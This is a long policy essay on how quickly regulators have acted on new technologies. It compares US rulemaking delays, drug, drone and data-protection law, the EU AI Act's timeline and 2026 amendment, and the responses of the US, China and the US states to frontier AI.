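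Other rules never reach the final stage, and every average in the table omits them. Public Citizen's data include 6,165 unfinished rulemakings of all kinds, which had already lasted 3.2 years on average. An agency may also never propose a rule because it expects strong opposition. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this. It is the most serious gap in the evidence, because never starting a rule is the worst kind of delay and researchers cannot measure how long it lasts.

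### What makes a rule fast or slow

A rule can be slow because the science is hard, because the procedure is long or because powerful people oppose it. Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* that nobody has good evidence on how much each cause contributes. He could measure one possible cause, formal White House review, which took up between 3% and 9% of the total time for economically significant rules in the years he examined. His figures do not include any time agencies may spend preparing for that review.

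Other studies that Coglianese describes also cast doubt on procedure as the main cause. One, by Stuart Shapiro, matched American states that impose different procedural hurdles on their agencies and found that party politics affected the pace of rulemaking but the hurdles did not. This suggests that politics can delay state agencies too, which matters for the choice between central and dispersed regulation.

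Officials sometimes delay rules on purpose. *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* describes an analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. The president, Congress and the courts can each undo a rule, so an agency has reason to hurry when they are friendly and to wait when they are hostile. Potter found that rules moved significantly more slowly when any of the three was more inclined to disagree with the agency, and that the rules' complexity did not explain the pattern. Some delays that look like inertia may therefore happen because officials are waiting for an election.

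Agencies can also move quickly when the White House wants them to. President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance, in March 2010, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, that July. By the end of 2012 his administration had issued 35 major final rules under the health law and 26 under Dodd-Frank, according to the Cato Institute. Many of the early health rules took effect before the public could comment on them.

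Those 61 rules show that large and disputed rules need not take seven years. But the count leaves out rules still in progress, so it does not show how much work remained. In 2016, almost eight years after the crash, Weissman was still complaining about Wall Street reforms that agencies had not completed. An administration can give some rules priority, but others then take longer. Officials and experts told GAO that this had happened at OSHA, where shifting attention to one standard had delayed several others.

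Agencies also have some control over their speed. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) studied economically significant rules that agencies sent to the White House for review between 2007 and 2010. Some agencies had one office write the draft and then pass it to lawyers and economists for approval, while others put all of these people on one team from the start. Each additional kind of specialist on the core team was associated with a reduction of more than 30% in the days needed to finish the rule.

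The faster rules did worse in court. When a rule took one standard deviation less time, a fairly large but not extreme difference, the chance that judges would set aside at least part of it was more than seven percentage points higher. Haste may have caused mistakes, but an administration may also hurry its most disputed rules, which would attract strong legal challenges at any speed.

An agency may gain nothing by issuing a rule quickly if a court then strikes it down. OSHA can issue emergency standards without the usual process, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983 because it found the legal test so hard to meet. It tried again during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested.

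OSHA also shows that rules an agency adopts quickly can become outdated. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to turn existing industry standards into law without asking for comments. OSHA adopted hundreds of requirements this way. GAO found that the vast majority had never changed, although machinery and equipment had advanced for four decades. The agency had no duty to review them, and each update had to go through the slow procedure that the originals had avoided.

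A regulator with no suitable rule may still be able to act. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. OSHA used this duty against a large retailer in 2009, after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, without first writing a crowd-control standard. Officials can act quickly under such a broad duty, but businesses know less in advance about what it requires.

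### Drugs, drones and personal data

The histories of three technologies show how much depends on what people may do while the regulator is still deciding.

In September 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No federal law required companies to test medicines for safety before selling them. Congress had been debating a stronger law since 1933, and the deaths led it to pass one. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, and its section on new drugs took effect the same day.

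Under the 1938 act, a company had to send safety evidence to the FDA before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. A company now also had to prove that its drug worked and wait for FDA approval before selling it, so a delay by the FDA kept the drug off the market instead of allowing its sale.

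Patients and companies complained about the waits that followed. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA committed to deadlines, and it used the money to hire more reviewers. Congressional auditors reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six. A refusal that lists what the company has to fix also meets the deadline.

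The FDA is quick partly because it applies settled criteria to one product at a time instead of writing a rule, and the company has already spent years on the clinical trials that supply the evidence. A ten-month product review is therefore not directly comparable to a seven-year rulemaking.

Civilian drones had a much slower start. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first authorised unmanned aircraft in the national airspace in 1990. In February 2007 it announced that nobody could fly one for business without its specific approval. Aviation rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board who could look out for other traffic, so drone operators could not comply with them. In 2008 the FAA set up a committee to advise on rules for small drones. In 2012 Congress told the agency to integrate drones into the airspace by September 30, 2015.

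The FAA proposed its main rule for commercial drones in February 2015, published the final version in June 2016 and applied it from August 29. The rule let businesses fly drones of less than 55 pounds in daylight, within the operator's sight and usually no higher than 400 feet. Until then, the agency had granted thousands of individual exemptions, beginning with film companies in 2014. It did not propose general rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight until August 2025.

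Commercial drone flights were banned by default, so the delay held back surveyors and film-makers more than it endangered the public. Hobbyists were free to fly, because in 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. As sales grew, the agency decided to register hobbyists' drones anyway. It announced the plan in October 2015 and had a rule in force by late December, without asking for comments first. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck the rule down for hobbyists because it broke the 2012 ban. Congress restored registration that December. The FAA made this rule faster than its other drone rules, and it was the one that failed in court, but more time would not have helped because the agency lacked the legal power to register hobbyists' drones.

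Existing rules can also take years to update, as European data-protection law did. The German state of Hesse passed the first data-protection law in 1970, and the European Union adopted a directive for all its members in October 1995. On January 25, 2012, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), pointing out that fewer than 1% of Europeans had used the internet 17 years earlier. Members of the European Parliament put forward nearly 4,000 amendments, and national governments had to settle their own differences. The EU adopted the regulation on April 27, 2016 and gave everyone two years to prepare, so it applied from May 25, 2018.

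Europeans had legal protection throughout those six years because the old directive still applied. It used technology-neutral terms such as "personal data" and "processing". In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that the directive let people ask Google to remove some search results about them, although Google did not exist when it was written.

The GDPR has proved adaptable in the same way. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later Italy's data-protection authority, without needing a new law, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored it at the end of April 2023, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

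Enforcement has often been far slower. On the day the GDPR began to apply, campaigners complained about the legal basis on which Facebook and Instagram used people's data for personalised advertising. The Irish authority, which leads on cases against the platforms' owner, announced its fines more than four and a half years later, in January 2023. Other national authorities had disputed its draft decisions, and a European board had to settle the dispute.

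| | First use | Formal proposal | Rule applied | Time from first use | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New drugs (US)** | Sale of the sulfanilamide liquid, September 1937 | First bill, June 1933 | June 1938 | 9 months | 5 years |
| **Small business drones (US)** | First FAA authorisation, 1990 | February 2015 | August 2016 | 26 years | 18 months |
| **Personal data on social networks (EU)** | Facebook opens to the public, September 2006 | January 2012 | May 2018 | Nearly 12 years | 6 years and 4 months |

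Drugs come first in the order if time is measured from the product, but drones come first if it is measured from the proposal. The choice of first use is also debatable. Cheap camera drones became common only after 2010, so it would be unreasonable to fault the FAA for not writing rules for them in 1990.

The causes of delay also differ. A disaster pushed the drug law through after years of argument, and user fees later gave the FDA the staff to apply it faster. The FAA had to rework rules that assumed a pilot on board, and it did little in public until Congress set a date. The GDPR took years because more than two dozen governments and the European Parliament had to agree on it, but the resulting wording was general enough to cover chatbots, which nobody had in mind at the time.

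### How far the record applies to AI

A strict rule on frontier models would have more in common with OSHA's standards than with a typical federal rule, because the evidence about danger is uncertain, compliance could be expensive, and the companies can afford long court cases. Several years would therefore be a more realistic forecast than 13 months, unless a president or Congress made the rule a priority. Simple duties, such as reporting incidents, might be adopted much faster. These forecasts rely on analogy, since none of the studies examined AI rules.

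The American studies also miss part of the lag because they only time agencies that already have the power to act. With AI, much of the delay in Washington has come earlier, while Congress has failed to agree on a general law. The averages above would exclude both the five years that the drug bill spent in Congress and the time before officials noticed that a technology needed rules.

The studies also cannot show whether the rules did any good. OSHA's hasty early standards went out of date, while the EU's slowly negotiated regulation was ready for ChatGPT. Researchers have studied how long rules take much more than how well they suit what they regulate, probably because duration is easy to measure.

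What happens during the wait for regulation may matter more than how long it lasts. Unlike drug companies and commercial drone operators, most AI developers can go ahead without permission, so late regulation leaves the public exposed to harm, as it did with the sulfanilamide liquid in 1937.

The record gives only limited help in choosing between one regulator and many. Almost all of the timing data come from central agencies, and Shapiro compared states' procedures but not whether states were faster than federal agencies. The evidence from the GDPR is mixed. Italy's authority could act against ChatGPT without waiting for the others, but disagreement among national authorities prolonged the Irish cases against Facebook and Instagram.

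The data count against the idea that central regulators are slow by nature. The Department of Education takes less than a year to make an economically significant rule, while OSHA takes more than twelve years. Both are central regulators in the same government and work under the same basic law on rulemaking, so centralisation cannot explain the difference.

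## Did the EU's AI Act keep up with AI?

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of whether a central authority can keep up with AI, because every stage of its history has a date. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Most everyday uses, such as spam filters, carry no special duties.

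The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final text on July 12, 2024, almost three years and three months later. The law came into force that August, but its parts apply on different dates, and a 2026 amendment moved several of those dates.

| Rule | Start of the clock | Rule applies | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring and seven other practices | Proposal, April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years and 9 months |
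| Duties for general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 years and 8 months, or 3 years and 8 months to enforcement |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | 6 years and 7 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | 7 years and 3 months |
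| Ban on AI that makes fake nude images | Investigation of the Grok chatbot, January 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 10 to 11 months |

The AI Act's high-risk rules on hiring will take slightly longer to go from proposal to application than the GDPR did. Negotiations took up a little less than half of that time, and the rest is the wait between agreeing the rules and applying them.

Counting from the proposal also understates the EU's delay. The public learned in 2018 that Amazon had tried out an AI hiring tool that marked down women's CVs, and counting from then, the lag is about nine years. Job applicants have some protection in the meantime, since European laws on discrimination and personal data already apply to employers who use AI.

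### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 draft attached duties to particular uses of AI. This worked for a program that only sorts CVs, but a general-purpose model can also write poems and filter spam, so it was unclear how the draft applied to it.

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes the common criticism that ChatGPT caught the EU unprepared, arguing that people had noticed the Act's gap on models like the one behind ChatGPT more than a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, pointed it out in August 2021. Slovenia, then chairing the Council of national governments, suggested treating such models separately that November, and France took up the idea in 2022. The Council had agreed on some duties for their providers by the end of that year, just as ChatGPT was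 becoming famous. The European Parliament proposed a fuller set of rules in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal in December.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these rules, so he has a reason to present them as a success. But the dates support his main point. Policymakers soon recognised the need for rules, and they reached a political deal just over a year after ChatGPT's release.

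The EU was also lucky in its timing, because it had not finished the law when ChatGPT came out and could still add a chapter on general-purpose models. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the Act would already have been in force without that chapter, and lawmakers would have had to amend it. The slow negotiation helped the rules fit the technology, but it also left companies free of the new duties until August 2025.

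Providers of general-purpose models must now document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open models have lighter duties. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

### Waiting for the standards

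The high-risk rules depend on harmonised standards, European technical standards that turn a law's general requirements into detailed instructions. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but it does not specify how to test a CV-sorting program or how many mistakes are too many. A standard can specify both. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat its product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply without following a standard, but it then has to work out what the law requires and persuade the authorities that its interpretation is correct.

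In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request and 18 months after the first deadline. The rest are still in development.

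The early request probably made the work harder. In May 2023 the Parliament had not yet adopted its negotiating position, so the experts had to start writing detailed tests for a law whose wording could still change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo sees a deeper problem. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, but she argues that a standard that suits one may be close to meaningless for another.

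Much of this delay arose outside the central regulator. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, and their experts have to reach broad agreement. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. But the Commission shares the blame, because it chose a design that depended on all these bodies. The official reasons for the postponement also include late guidance and "common specifications", which the Commission itself can write as a substitute for standards.

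### A code in place of standards

For general-purpose models, the EU used a quicker tool, a Code of Practice that companies could follow until standards existed. The Act required the AI Office, part of the Commission, to arrange it. Nearly a thousand participants contributed to the drafting, which took about nine months. The AI Office published the code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began to apply.

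The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. More than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Signing the code of practice gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission presents the code as a comparable practical tool, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a standard gives a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

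The code still shows that a central body can produce detailed guidance in less than a year, and the AI Office can update it without amending the law. The comparison with the high-risk standards is a little unfair because the code applies to a few dozen companies that build similar products, while the standards have to serve thousands of firms in many industries. A voluntary code is also easier to agree on because companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did.

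### The computing-power threshold

The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates this figure as six operations for every parameter in the model and every token, or piece of text, in the training data. Suppose that a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

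6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The model falls just short of the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and put it over the threshold, though the extra text would probably make little difference to how dangerous it is. The main advantage of the threshold is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities need a finished model. Raposo doubts that the rule is so simple in practice, and thinks only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether they have crossed the threshold.

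The threshold, which dates from 2023, is also outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Act defines the capabilities it is concerned with relative to the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold matches that definition less well as those models improve. It can also miss some capable models, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, or let a model do more computing while it works on a question, which does not count as training.

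Missing a dangerous model is worse than including too many models, though including too many costs their developers money and gives the AI Office more to supervise. The Commission can guard against missing one by designating a model below the threshold, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models.

Lawmakers expected the 10²⁵ threshold to go out of date, so they gave the Commission the power to change it by a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Experts and national governments had already urged an update when Bertuzzi wrote, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still unchanged when Raposo criticised it in September. Companies benefit from a stable threshold, but the legislative process does not explain the delay.

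### What the AI Office has begun to enforce

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

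The Office has started cautiously. It has been holding technical discussions with developers since 2025, and the European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. Discussions can correct a problem faster than a formal case, which a company may contest in court for years. But outsiders learn little from a discussion that ends without a published decision, so they can't easily tell whether the Office is persuading companies or only listening to them.

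Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. According to Uuk, the Office has more than 125 people, compared with the 140 or more planned in 2024, and they do many jobs besides supervising models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

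### The amendment of 2026

By late 2025 the high-risk rules were less than a year from applying, but companies lacked the standards for meeting them, and many countries had no supervisory authority. On November 19 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws that would delay the high-risk rules. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, and the Parliament adopted its own on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed it.

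The Parliament approved the amendment on June 16 and the Council on June 29, according to the text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Parliament's research service gives May 29 as the adoption date, but the regulation's text is the authoritative source. The presidents of the two institutions signed the amendment on July 8, and the EU published it on July 24. It came into force on July 27, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied.

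The amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, which is fast for an EU law, but companies spent those months not knowing whether they had to be ready by August 2. It then gave them 16 more months for uses such as hiring and 12 more for AI inside regulated products.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules generally do not cover a system that was on the market before they apply, unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a CV-sorting program in November 2027 and keep using it under the old law, and the seller could supply further copies of the same design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For private systems, much will depend on what counts as a significant change, since companies update most AI products often.

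Raposo argues that the amendment mostly postponed problems that lie in the Act's design. She points to standards that try to cover every sector, too few bodies qualified to assess products, and unclear boundaries between authorities. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the new deadline.

The European Union argues in the amendment's preamble that, without standards, guidance and national authorities, applying the rules on time would have raised costs sharply and put the rules' effectiveness at risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the law's main provisions.

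This is a good reason for some delay, because a rule protects few people if companies do not know how to follow it and no authority is ready to enforce it. But it does not address Raposo's complaint about the design. Besides changing dates, the amendment temporarily lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices check the AI in them, which should ease the shortage. The EU also responded to its implementation problems by centralising more, giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In those cases the Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties.

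The Commission first proposed to make the new dates depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or postpone again.

### The ban on fake nudes

The same amendment contains the fastest rule in the Act's history. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images, possibly including images of children, appeared there. The investigation concerned Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Commission did not need the AI Act to investigate, because the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms, already gave it that power.

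The Commission had proposed its amendment two months earlier, and lawmakers used it to add a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Parliament gave final approval about five months after the investigation began, and the ban has applied since December 2.

Nobody may sell an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. A company with a general image generator breaks the rule only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule if they set out to make the images. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the current state of the art and demonstrably work, so the required protection should rise as the technology improves. Companies still cannot be sure in advance what counts as reasonable,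 as with other general wording.

Even this rule came long after the harm began. An app called DeepNude was turning photographs of women into fake nudes in 2019, more than seven years before the ban applied. The Grok scandal sped up the decision, but many people had already been harmed by then.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The harm was easy to understand, few politicians wanted to defend it, and the ban did not depend on a new technical standard. Lawmakers already had a suitable bill in front of them because the rest of the Act was running late. Without that bill, the Commission would have had to draft a proposal first.

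### Is the Act a "rigidity trap"?

*A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) compares how the EU and the United States regulate AI. Harcourt and colleagues find that the EU tries to anticipate risks and impose a comprehensive set of rules, which makes it hard to adapt the rules later, while American states legislate on particular risks once they are clear. They consider the American approach more enforceable and better for learning, because states can copy what works elsewhere.

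The University of Exeter's press release on the study, *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, calls the EU's position a "rigidity trap". The rules are hard to change because agreeing on them took so much political effort. Trein says in the release that adjusting the Act in response to evidence has already proved harder than repealing parts of it.

The amendment partly supports this. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, took most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach and softened a duty to train staff, but they left the standards system and the computing threshold largely as they were. Yet in the same eight months, they also used the bill to add the ban on fake nudes and strengthen the AI Office. The addition of general-purpose models is weaker evidence against the trap because lawmakers made it before the Act became law.

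The comparison with America is also hard to interpret. The EU and the United States differ in their courts, their politics, the size of their AI industries and their style of regulation, and any of these could explain why one set of rules is easier to enforce. The EU's rules on general-purpose models had also been enforceable for only a few months by the end of 2026.

In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), law professor Thibault Schrepel proposes writing limits into the Act, for example on compliance costs for small companies, and having the EU revise the law whenever evidence shows that a limit has been exceeded. This would make it harder for lawmakers to ignore a rule that was working badly. They would still have to agree on a replacement, and officials may leave an outdated rule alone even when they can change it quickly, as they did with the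 computing threshold.

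## How quickly have the United States, China and Britain acted?

Other governments faced the same technology as the EU under different laws and politics, so their records help show whether the EU's pace was typical. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 is a convenient common starting point for timing their responses. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied two years and eight months later.

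| Measure | First published draft | Adopted | Applied | Time from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | None needed | March 2023 | March 2023 | 4 months |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 8½ months |
| US executive order on AI | None | October 2023 | January 2024 (revoked January 2025) | 14 months |
| China's labelling rules | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | 2 years and 9 months |
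| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 years and 1 month |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 4 years and 1 month |
| British law on frontier models | None by the end of 2025 | – | – | – |

Measuring from ChatGPT's release is fair to the Italian order and the Chinese interim measures, which dealt with chatbots, but harsh on California and New York, whose laws address catastrophes that few people expected the models of 2022 to cause. Measured from their first drafts, China's labelling rules and California's SB 53 each took about a year to take effect.

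### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industries that matter to national defence. Starting in January 2024, companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and hand over the results of their safety tests.

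The Commerce Department still had to write a rule to make the reports regular. It proposed one in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked the order that day (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An executive order needs only the president's signature, so this one could be issued and cancelled quickly.

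### A testing centre that cannot stop a release

The US government's testing centre continued after the order ended. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

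Its main work, testing models, has changed less than its name. The centre announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that the testers can find capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

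These tests can find flaws in time for a company to fix them. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day, faster than any rulemaking could work. But OpenAI cooperated and made the fix voluntarily. The centre has no power to demand a model or stop its release. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of the results.

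Even the centre's place in the government is unsettled. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information.

### Ten days in June

In spring 2026 the Trump administration prepared a new executive order on advanced AI. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of" America's lead in AI, as quoted in the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

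He signed a reduced version, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

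Ten days later, on June 12, the same administration ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and covered Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a limited, less capable version that Anthropic had just released to the public. The government feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

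The letter came a few days after Fable 5's public release. Newsday (2026) describes it as an export control, a kind of restriction governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from rival countries. The government did not seek public comment on the letter, which set no standard that another company could follow. The letter also led to American customers losing access to models that the government had not tried to keep from them. About two weeks later the government allowed a partial release of Mythos 5, according to the German broadcaster DW.

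The order worked because Anthropic had not published the weights, so no outsider held a copy that the letter could not reach.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration had moved to create exactly the licensing regime that its order disclaimed. That may read too much into one letter to one company. But other developers had a strong reason to join the "voluntary" scheme after seeing what the government could do to a model it disliked.

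The White House declared its voluntary AI testing framework final on August 3, two days after the deadline, but did not publish the text, the tests or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

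Two months is very quick for a scheme of this kind, but secrecy makes it hard to judge what the officials achieved in that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might also help criminals. That reason does not justify hiding which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly.

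### The September accord and a divided Congress

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of large AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The signers included OpenAI's president, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

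The accord is purely soft law. Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, described its commitments as voluntary. If an auditor finds that a company's controls are failing, nothing in the published commitments lets the government punish the company. According to the text, however, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

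Congress has not done so. Two weeks before the accord, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among its members and a president who still opposed regulation. In late September the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Members had made many proposals. In June a bipartisan pair in the House published a framework that would put existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

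In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono observes that members of the Congress elected in November have shown an appetite for strict AI regulation. Kornbluh lists new bills and proposals, from incident reporting to a dedicated AI agency. But Londono stresses that any law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strict law would need broad support in Congress or Trump's consent.

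Congress can legislate on AI when its members agree. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Senators introduced it in June 2024, Trump signed it in May 2025, and the duty on platforms took effect a year later. That took nearly two years, for the same easily understood harm that prompted the EU's fastest rule.

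### California and New York

Without a federal law, state legislatures have moved first. McGuire cites a count of more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, though most bills fail and many of these dealt with narrow matters. Two laws, one in California and one in New York, address the danger that frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe.

California nearly had such a law a year earlier. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts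 for advice.

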